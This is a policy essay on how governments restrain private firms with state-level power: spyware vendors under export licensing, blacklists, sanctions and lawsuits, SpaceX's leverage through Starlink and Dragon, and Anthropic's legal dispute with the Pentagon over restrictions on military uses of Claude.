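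By one measure, commercial vendors now keep up with the spy agencies of large states. Google tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker can fix them. It counted 90 in 2025 and could attribute 42 of them, including 18 to commercial vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). The count excludes attacks Google missed, and a careful intelligence agency may leave fewer traces than a vendor with many customers.

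Five vendors illustrate the controls:

| Vendor | Main base | Product | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Israel | Pegasus | US blacklist, 2021; lost to WhatsApp in court, 2025 |
| Hacking Team | Italy | Remote Control System | Lost its general export license, 2016 |
| FinFisher | Germany | FinSpy | Prosecution for unlicensed export, 2023 |
| Intellexa | Greece and other European countries | Predator | US blacklist, 2023, and sanctions, 2024 |
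| Paragon | Israel, with American owners | Graphite | Israeli licensing; US purchase rules |

Evidence suggests that vendors help operate the products they sell, although they usually maintain that only the customer does. If they only delivered a product, they would resemble aircraft manufacturers and would not hold a state-level capability. WhatsApp's lawyers argued from NSO's testimony that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. Intellexa could remotely access its customers' systems, even those on government premises, according to leaked training videos analyzed in Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025). Vendors can also refuse service, and NSO testified that it had cut off ten customers for misuse.

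Cyber-offense vendors are weakest on the last of the five tests, because their home state can often replace them. Israel's intelligence services, for example, trained many of the vendors' founders and have their own tools. Most of the vendors' customers have no such alternative.

### The Wassenaar controls of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states about which arms and dual-use goods to license. It isn't binding, so each member has to put the lists into its own law. In December 2013, after researchers had found European spyware on the devices of activists in Bahrain and elsewhere, the members added a control on "intrusion software". It covers the systems that create, deliver and command such programs, and the technology for developing them. The members left out the program that ends up on a victim's phone, because otherwise a victim who crossed a border with the phone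 would have become an exporter.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed export rules in May 2015, and security researchers objected that "technology for developing intrusion software" also described their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then sends the exploit to a manufacturer in another country. Under the proposal, sending it could require a license, and so could a conversation between two colleagues if one was a foreigner. Google expected to need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications.

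BIS dropped the proposal, and American diplomats reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt information that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rules took effect in March 2022. Without the exemption, Anthropic might have needed licenses to tell foreign software makers about flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in their products.

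The researchers were right that the wording was too broad. European Union governments had applied the original text since the end of 2014, and there is little sign that they used it against researchers, but a rule is poorly written if it is harmless only because officials ignore most of what it covers. Its larger weakness was that the members agreed on what to license but not on when to refuse a license, so each government could still approve any customer it liked.

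### Israeli licenses as a tool of diplomacy

Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its lists. Under a 2007 law, a vendor needs the defense ministry's permission to market its product to a foreign government, and separate permission to export it. NSO often cites this requirement as proof that a state has vetted its customers.

The ministry had diplomatic reasons for approving the sales. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after buying Pegasus, and that sales to Arab governments had helped prepare the 2020 Abraham Accords, in which several of them established relations with Israel. The size of the effect is uncertain because votes and treaties have many causes. The newspaper's account of Saudi Arabia is more specific. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, NSO suspended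 the kingdom's access, then restored it the next year with the Israeli government's encouragement. When the export license expired in 2020, the ministry at first declined to renew it, but reversed that decision after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman telephoned the Israeli prime minister.

Israel restricted sales when its interests required it. It refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, apparently to avoid offending Russia. In November 2021, three weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO, Israel cut the number of countries to which firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico were among those it dropped.

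Israeli licensing therefore changed whom NSO served, though mainly to suit Israeli foreign policy. The export-control law was older than the company, but Israel cut the list of approved countries in 2021, after years of reported abuse. Part of the trade moved beyond the reach of Israeli licensing. QuaDream, an Israeli competitor, closed in 2023, and some Israeli specialists set up new firms in Barcelona. Tal Dilian, the former Israeli intelligence officer who founded Intellexa, had already built his business in Cyprus and Greece. The Israeli state kept access to the capability throughout, and reportedly asked NSO to help trace hostages after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

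### Hacking Team and FinFisher

In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, a company in Milan. The files showed that its customers included the governments of Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan as well as the FBI. Leaked emails also showed that Italy's economic ministry had begun to block the company's exports on human-rights grounds in late 2014, then relented after Hacking Team lobbied its contacts in the government. In 2015 the ministry gave it a general license covering about 46 countries.

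The ministry revoked that license on March 31, 2016. Hacking Team could still sell within the European Union, but it needed separate permission for each sale outside. Egypt was one of the countries on the license, and Italian newspapers linked the decision to the murder there, two months earlier, of the Italian student Giulio Regeni. The leak had already hurt the company by exposing its code and customers, so it is hard to tell how much damage losing the license did. In 2019 a new owner took over and renamed the company Memento Labs. In 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky traced attacks on organizations in Russia and Belarus to Memento's spyware. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was his company's and blamed a government customer for exposing it.

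German prosecutors pursued a criminal case against FinFisher, a group of companies in Munich. In 2017 the group's surveillance software, FinSpy, appeared on a website that imitated one used by the Turkish opposition. Its makers had built that version in 2016, when exports to Turkey already required a license, and the German government said it had issued none. In 2019 four civil-society groups filed a criminal complaint based on these facts. Police searched FinFisher's offices in 2020, prosecutors seized its accounts, and it filed for insolvency in early 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service for about €5 million without a license, using a company in Bulgaria to hide the deal.

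In both cases, the control came after the harm and depended on outsiders. An anonymous hacker exposed Hacking Team, and activists did much of the investigating of FinFisher in Munich. FinFisher stopped trading, which is the clearest change in conduct that any license control has produced in this market. The German state did not give up spyware, however. Its federal police, who had already bought FinSpy, bought a modified version of Pegasus from NSO in 2020.

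### Why a home state licenses loosely

A vendor brings its home state export income, skilled jobs and a place for former intelligence officers to work without leaving the country. Each sale is also a favor to the buying government. Whenever the license comes up for renewal, the home state can repeat the favor or threaten to withhold it, as in the Saudi case.

These sales mostly harm people abroad. A journalist in Mexico City or a lawyer in Riyadh is unlikely to learn which official approved the sale and cannot vote in Israel, just as Bengali farmers could not vote in Britain. License decisions are secret, and in Israel the ministry that makes them is also responsible for the country's arms exports. Officials can also argue that if they refuse a sale, a vendor in another country will make it. That is often true, but every vendor's home state can use the same argument.

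A country without Israel's diplomatic ambitions can also license spyware loosely. In 2022 the Greek government admitted that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Governments tend to tighten loose licensing only when it causes them trouble at home, through a scandal, the murder of a citizen or pressure from an important ally. Israel had heard complaints about Pegasus for years, but it shortened its list of approved export destinations after a single announcement from Washington.

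### American blacklists and purchase rules

On November 3, 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List. American firms need a license to supply the foreign organizations on this list with controlled goods or software. The department said both companies had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists. The listing was unusual because both companies were from a close ally of the United States and had operated with that ally's permission. The department added Intellexa to the list in July 2023.

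The listing weakened NSO but did not close it. Within weeks the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the company dismissed about 100 of its 700 employees, and L3Harris, an American defense contractor, dropped a plan to buy its technology after the White House objected. NSO's chief executive later testified that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Its heavy existing debts and an investigation of Pegasus, published by newspapers around the world in the summer of 2021, also contributed to its troubles. NSO still spent $59 million on research in 2024.

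In March 2023, President Biden signed an executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. A vendor could fail this test if someone had used its product against Americans, or if it sold to governments that spied on dissidents. By then the administration had identified at least 50 American officials abroad as confirmed or suspected targets of spyware. Agencies may still buy from vendors that pass. This gives vendors a financial reason to choose customers carefully, because the American government can pay more than most of the customers they would have to give up.

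In February 2024 the State Department also adopted a policy of denying visas to people involved in misusing spyware, and two months later it applied the policy to 13 people. Visa bans are very easy for a government to impose, and they reach the individuals who profit, even if they rename their company. But the bans only matter to people who want to visit the United States.

### The Intellexa sanctions

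The Treasury went further against Intellexa by imposing sanctions, which freeze a target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Many foreign banks then refuse to deal with the target too. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, an associate named Sara Hamou and five companies, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. In September it added five more people and another company because the group had kept selling.

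Intellexa survived this as well. Amnesty International found Predator on the phone of an Angolan journalist who had received a malicious link in 2024. The company did not answer questions about it, according to Amnesty's *Angola* (2026). Amnesty's *Journalism under attack* (2026) reports that someone used Predator against a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in 2025. Google linked Intellexa to at least 15 of the 70 zero-days its analysts had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. The security firm Recorded Future found less Predator activity in 2025 but cautioned that Intellexa might have become better at hiding its servers.

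On December 30, 2025, the Treasury took Hamou and two of the others off its sanctions list. According to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, the Treasury had described Hamou as a specialist in offshore companies and Merom Harpaz as a top executive of the group. The third, Andrea Gambazzi, owned a company that held the distribution rights to Predator. The department gave no reason in its press release, but told Reuters that the removal was part of "the normal administrative process" (The Hacker News, 2025) and that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

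Removing people from a sanctions list can be justified, because sanctions are supposed to change behavior and nobody has a reason to leave a sanctioned company if the sanctions never end. But the Treasury, which kept Dilian on the list, did not publish evidence that these three had left. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Elizabeth Warren and four other Democrats complained that the Treasury had removed them three weeks after committee staff asked for a briefing on how Intellexa was evading the sanctions, and without first giving that briefing.

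Together, the American measures cost vendors money and pushed Israel to tighten its licensing. They came after the spying they were meant to punish, and Intellexa moved business among companies in several countries to get around the measures. The American government lost little, because it could still buy from vendors it had not blacklisted.

### *WhatsApp v. NSO*

In the spring of 2019, NSO's system used WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 WhatsApp users with Pegasus. WhatsApp and its owner, now called Meta, sued in California that October. NSO replied that it had acted for foreign governments and so shared their immunity from American courts. A privateer's commission had similarly protected him from a charge of piracy. The courts rejected NSO's argument because American law gives this immunity to states and bodies that belong to them, and NSO was a private company. The Supreme Court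 declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and California anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 for the cost of dealing with the attack and about $167 million in punitive damages, 376 times as much. In October Hamilton held that the punitive damages could not exceed nine times the actual loss and reduced them to $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. The total, about $4.4 million, was less than a tenth of NSO's research spending in 2024.

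Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction that bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO appealed and told the court that the order threatened its existence, which suggests it feared the injunction more than the fine. The order was still in force in June 2026, when Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had blocked messages that tried to get users to click malicious links, and Meta attributed the messages to NSO, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

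Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt on October 16. WhatsApp's evidence came from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp did not explain in detail how he had recognized them, because NSO could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton called this a "calculated risk" and found that the evidence fell short of the clear and convincing proof required for contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, replied that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

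A court should not punish a company based on a method the company cannot examine, but a plaintiff that reveals the method may lose the means of catching the next attack. Judges in other cases deal with this by letting only lawyers and independent experts see secret evidence, so Krapiva's warning is too broad. However, the plaintiff still has to trust everyone who gets access.

The WhatsApp case revealed much about NSO, including its prices, and established that it could be held liable. Its effect on NSO's conduct is less certain. According to court records, NSO kept using WhatsApp to install Pegasus until May 2020, seven months after the suit began. A final judgment took six years, and the order about WhatsApp does not prevent attacks through other apps or by other vendors, or require any foreign government to stop using Pegasus.

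### The Greek convictions

The Greek spyware affair began in 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and an opposition leader said that Predator had been used against them. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs. In February 2026 a court convicted Dilian and three others of violating the confidentiality of personal data. Each was sentenced to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve at most eight years. The sentence does not require them to be jailed before their appeal, due to be heard in December. Eight victims are also suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

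Dilian answers that he sold Predator only to governments and that they were responsible for how they used it. In July 2026 he stated in a court document that he had lawfully sold it to Greek state authorities, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). Two opposition parties asked prosecutors to act on this statement. The government has denied any political involvement in the wiretapping. Dilian has an interest in shifting the blame, but if he is right, the court has convicted the seller and no one from the agency that did the spying. Koukakis, whom the intelligence service had also monitored by ordinary means, has taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

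### New names and new owners

Blacklists identify companies by name, which a company can change. Candiru had five registered names between 2014 and 2020, the last being Saito Tech. Vendors also sell through resellers, which can hide both the product and its maker. At least ten resellers sold spyware in Mexico, where some contracts for Pegasus did not mention NSO.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has made the most thorough attempt to map this market. Its researchers identify firms that have advertised spyware or are linked to it by court records, leaks or credible reporting, then use company registers to trace their owners, investors and suppliers. The first edition, published in 2024, found 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors, and the largest groups were individuals (179) and investors (95), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem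 Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. The second edition, *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), covers the years to 2024 and lists 561 entities in 46 countries.

The researchers added 130 entities, but only 43 dated from 2024 and the rest were older ones they had missed, so the 29 percent increase does not measure the market's growth in a year. Only four of the additions were vendors. The researchers counted firms as active unless they found evidence of closure. Registers in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates provide little information, so the sample is likely to be least complete in these countries, where much of the business is.

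The number of US-based investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, which made the United States the largest investing country. AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, bought into Paragon in late 2024. Another American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after the Commerce Department had blacklisted it. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds had taken control of it. David Friedman, President Trump's first ambassador to Israel, became NSO's executive chairman. The company stayed in Israel under Israeli licensing.

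These deals were possible because the Entity List limits what Americans may sell to a listed firm but does not forbid them to buy the firm. Graham and colleagues see this as an enforcement gap that undermines American policy. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, argues that the investment is welcome because Washington can put more pressure on American owners than on foreign ones. This is plausible in principle, since officials can summon an investor in California to a hearing and threaten his other businesses. But American owners can also lobby Washington more easily, and NSO's choice of chairman suggests that the company values access to officials.

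### The case for licensed sales, and the reply

Vendors have a serious argument for their trade. When criminals use encrypted apps, a wiretap at the telephone company yields nothing. A government could weaken encryption for everyone, give up on some investigations, or break into particular suspects' phones with a judge's permission. Vendors say they make the last option available to police forces that could not develop the tools themselves. In 2014, four American computer scientists argued that police hacking was better than building weaknesses into products, but added that the police should report the flaws they use so that manufacturers can fix them. Vendors keep flaws secret because disclosure would destroy their commercial value.

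Pegasus has helped catch dangerous people. Mexican officials used it in the hunt for the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, but operators in Mexico also aimed it at journalists and at campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. A license for Mexico covered both uses because export officials approve the customer, not each target.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that examines infected phones, has documented such cases for more than a decade. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), one of its reports, concludes with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. Investigators found that at least 14 people in Serbia, including activists and opposition politicians, had been targets of advanced spyware that year in the weeks before local elections. Serbia was not among the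 37 countries on the shortened Israeli list that Calcalist published. Either the list has changed, the operator was another government, or the license failed to prevent this use.

The group also reported in October 2026 that attackers, with help from a company called Discover-Tech, had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with Candiru's spyware. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* describes Discover-Tech as a supplier to several vendors. A license or blacklist that applied only to the spyware's maker would not cover Discover-Tech.

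Researchers like these mainly see abuses because journalists and activists, rather than drug traffickers, bring them phones to examine. Their findings therefore cannot show what share of all use is abusive, but they do show that vendor vetting and official licensing, even together, have failed to prevent abuse in many countries.

Paragon, which promised to sell only to democracies that respect rights, is the best test of whether a more careful vendor can do better. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users, including an Italian journalist and members of a group that rescues migrants at sea, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's Graphite spyware. Paragon then ended its contracts with Italy, acting on its promise only after WhatsApp had discovered the problem. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored members of the rescue group,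 but it found no evidence that they had targeted the journalist.

A closed AI developer would find it harder to claim it didn't know what its customers were doing, since their requests pass through its own servers. This access allowed Anthropic to detect the Chinese spying campaign of 2025. But an intelligence agency may not accept that the developer can read its requests.

### American purchases and the Pall Mall Process

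American agencies also bought spyware from these vendors. The FBI bought Pegasus in 2019 to test it and decided in 2021 not to use it in investigations. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract for Graphite. The Biden administration suspended the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the executive order, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in August 2025.

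In July 2026 Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded that ICE explain its purchase of Graphite spyware, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. He also asked whether ICE had used Graphite inside the United States (Shaw, 2026, *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*). Two months later ICE set aside $96 million over five years for the Israeli company Cellebrite, 170 percent more than its previous contract (Neal, 2026, *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*). Cellebrite's systems extract data from phones that agents already hold, so they carry less risk of secret surveillance than Graphite.

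The strictness of the 2023 order therefore depends on the officials who apply it. An agency that wants a product has to judge whether the vendor poses a significant risk, and the public seldom sees its reasons. American purchases also weaken the US message to other governments, since a minister in Belgrade or Athens can point out that the United States buys spyware too.

Britain and France have tried to get buyers of hacking tools to agree on common rules. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process with a declaration that governments, technology companies and civil-society groups signed. In April 2025 more than twenty governments, including Greece and Italy, endorsed a code of practice for states. They pledged to use hacking tools only under law and with independent oversight, to consider a vendor's record before buying, and to control exports.

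The code isn't binding and has no inspectors, so a government that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Buyers could still restrain vendors, which the vendors' home states have not done. If the richest customers refused to deal with any vendor that also sold to repressive governments, vendors would have to choose between the two groups and couldn't avoid the choice by moving to another country. But repressive governments could still buy from vendors that had no hope of selling to the richest customers. Israel, home to more of the best-known vendors than any other country, has also not endorsed the code.

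## When the state depends on a firm that can refuse

A government can restrain a vendor by refusing to buy its product, but only if the government can do without that product. American agencies can choose among several spyware vendors. But in June 2025 only one American company could fly astronauts to the International Space Station, and its chief executive threatened to retire the spacecraft.

A state depends on a firm when it cannot replace what the firm supplies in time. For a battalion that loses its communications during an attack, that means within a few minutes. Because the firm can refuse, this dependence gives it power over what the state does.

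A firm's power over the state depends on what it refuses. A firm that declines a sale usually leaves the customer time to look elsewhere. In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and other companies took over the work. A firm can also sell its product but limit what the customer may do with it, as Anthropic did when it barred two military uses of its models. The most dangerous refusal is to cut off a service that the customer already relies on, because the customer has probably stopped looking for alternatives.

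### How SpaceX came to dominate launch

According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, SpaceX lifted close to 80 percent of all mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2014. Its share of the American total in 2025 was 94 percent. It owes its lead to reusable rockets and its own satellite network, Starlink.

For half a century, launch companies threw away each rocket after one flight, a habit inherited from missile engineering. Recovering the booster, the large first stage, saves money on every later flight but requires a big investment first. A company that spent $1 billion on making boosters recoverable and saved $30 million per reuse would break even after about 33 reuses. That would take almost seven years at five reuses a year, but four months at a hundred a year. Launches were expensive, so customers were scarce, and no company flew often enough to make the investment pay.

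SpaceX first landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015. It then created demand for its rockets by becoming its own biggest customer. Its Starlink network needed thousands of satellites and hundreds of launches, and cheap launches made the network affordable. The average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to below $4,000 by 2025. Starlink made a profit of around $4.4 billion that year, as much as NASA's budget for space operations, and SpaceX could spend it on the next generation of rockets. Starlink's nearly 10,000 satellites also take up orbits and radio frequencies that a later competitor would need.

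SpaceX's share of launched mass overstates how much other customers depend on it, since most of its launches carry its own satellites. A government also cares less about tonnes than about whether anyone else can carry a particular cargo on a particular date. In 2025, United Launch Alliance could also launch American spy satellites, but no second American company could carry astronauts.

### Starlink in Ukraine

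As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, and SpaceX switched the service on within hours. Ukrainian units soon used it to direct drones and artillery.

Later that year Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers to switch off coverage there during the attack. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected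 his account to say that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage and that Musk had declined to extend it. Musk later gave another reason for refusing, which was that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval.

The report on Kherson is more serious. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Drone crews lost their video, artillery units had trouble aiming, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine took the town later that fall. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify any errors. If Reuters is right, a private owner remotely cut off a friendly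 army's coverage in the middle of an operation.

Ukraine had little legal protection against such a decision. It got the service through donations, foreign aid and ordinary subscriptions. In October 2022 Musk said SpaceX could not pay for it indefinitely, then changed his mind. The Pentagon took over some of the payments under a contract announced in June 2023. Three months later Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances from commercial suppliers that their services would be available in wartime. SpaceX also began to offer Starshield, a military version of the service. Isaacson writes that SpaceX sold or licensed control of some of these satellites and services to the American government, which could then decide how to use them.

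These contracts protected the United States better than they protected Ukraine. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink if it did not agree to a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. A foreign customer depends on both the firm and the firm's home government, and a contract between those two does not guarantee the customer anything.

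### The threat to retire Dragon

On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel about a spending bill, President Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Elon Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. He withdrew the threat a few hours later, after a user on X advised both men to cool off.

NASA had tried to avoid depending on a single company. In 2014 it hired two to carry its astronauts, Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion. Boeing's Starliner first flew with a crew in June 2024, but it had thruster problems and returned without them. The two astronauts came back nine months late in SpaceX's Dragon, and without it NASA would have had to ask Russia for seats.

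Both threats were partly bluff. SpaceX would have lost contracts worth billions, and the government could have sued it. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Marcuzzi and Terzi take the episode to show that a state can seek a firm's cooperation but cannot compel it. This slightly understates the state's power, because SpaceX needs a federal license for every launch. Withholding licenses would have punished the company, but it would also have grounded the only American spacecraft that could carry a crew to the station.

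### Why rivalry between states discourages regulation

Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute such weakness to competition between governments. The United States is racing China to the Moon and considers dominance in space essential to its position on Earth. SpaceX's lead is therefore a national asset, and anything that slows the company may help China, so no administration has a strong short-term reason to restrain it. As the company grows, its working practices become the rules for everyone else, and it becomes harder to restrain.

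They find the same pattern in the chartered companies, which also obstructed their own governments' diplomacy. The Dutch East India Company undermined Dutch attempts to reconcile with Portugal. After its men killed English East India Company employees at Ambon, in the Spice Islands, it resisted a settlement for decades, even though the Dutch Republic and England needed each other as allies.

One objection is that a new technology could displace SpaceX before it becomes entrenched, as rivals displaced several of the chartered companies. The two authors reply that SpaceX is about ten years ahead, long enough for its practices to become norms. Blue Origin, its closest American challenger in reusable rockets, landed its first orbital booster in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX did. Others point to Antarctica, which rival states have governed together since 1959. But nobody has found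 a way to make much money from Antarctica, so the treaty has never faced commercial pressure.

The government's treatment of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the argument. The United States was racing China in AI as well, and yet within four months it blacklisted one of its leading developers and stopped the release of two of that company's models under export law. Rivalry did not protect Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could do most of the same work. Competition with another state seems to protect an industry as a whole, and a single firm only when it has no domestic substitute. (The government's gentler treatment of Starship in 2025 fits the argument, but Musk's personal influence explains it just as well.)

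### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). Almost none of these facts are contested.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work and in July 2025 won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

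That fall the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its internal AI portal and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

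On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

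At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal papers followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were "very close".

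Anthropic could not have enforced either restriction by technical means. The Pentagon was running finished copies of Claude through its contractors, and Anthropic could not see the prompts, or change or switch off a copy in use. This left it in a weaker position than SpaceX had in Kherson, and weaker than it has with ordinary customers, who use models on servers it controls. Its main leverage was over future models, since the military would need new ones every few months to keep up.

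### Two courts, two answers

Lin struck down the measures on several grounds:

- Officials had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's own memorandum said that the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- They had given Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply, which violated its right to due process. A reply would have mattered, because the memorandum wrongly assumed that the company could disable Claude during an operation.
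- The designation did not fit the law that Hegseth had used, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". Lin read this as aimed at secret acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.
- Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work, and the assessment came from the official negotiating the contract instead of the under secretary for intelligence, as the rules require.
- The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic.

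Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext. She noted that the Defense Production Act is for companies essential to national defense, and that Hegseth had threatened to use it on Anthropic three days before he called the company a danger. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and confirmed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

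The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

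On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the act (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while Rao had described Claude as a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

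The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The older law requires a risk from an adversary, while the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person". A judge who considers every advanced model unpredictable can more easily find a risk under the 2018 act. But the same reasoning would apply to the models that the Pentagon bought instead, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

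In practice the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling ended the wider boycott and the ban across the rest of the government. The government had already appealed her preliminary March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided.

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's best argument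 may be its complaint about notice. In August the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard the Chinese company Hesai before labeling it a military company. But it left that label in force while the Pentagon corrected the error, so Anthropic could win on this point and stay blacklisted.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a firm to accept national defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In March 2020, Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it on Anthropic, so no court has ruled on how it applies to an AI model.

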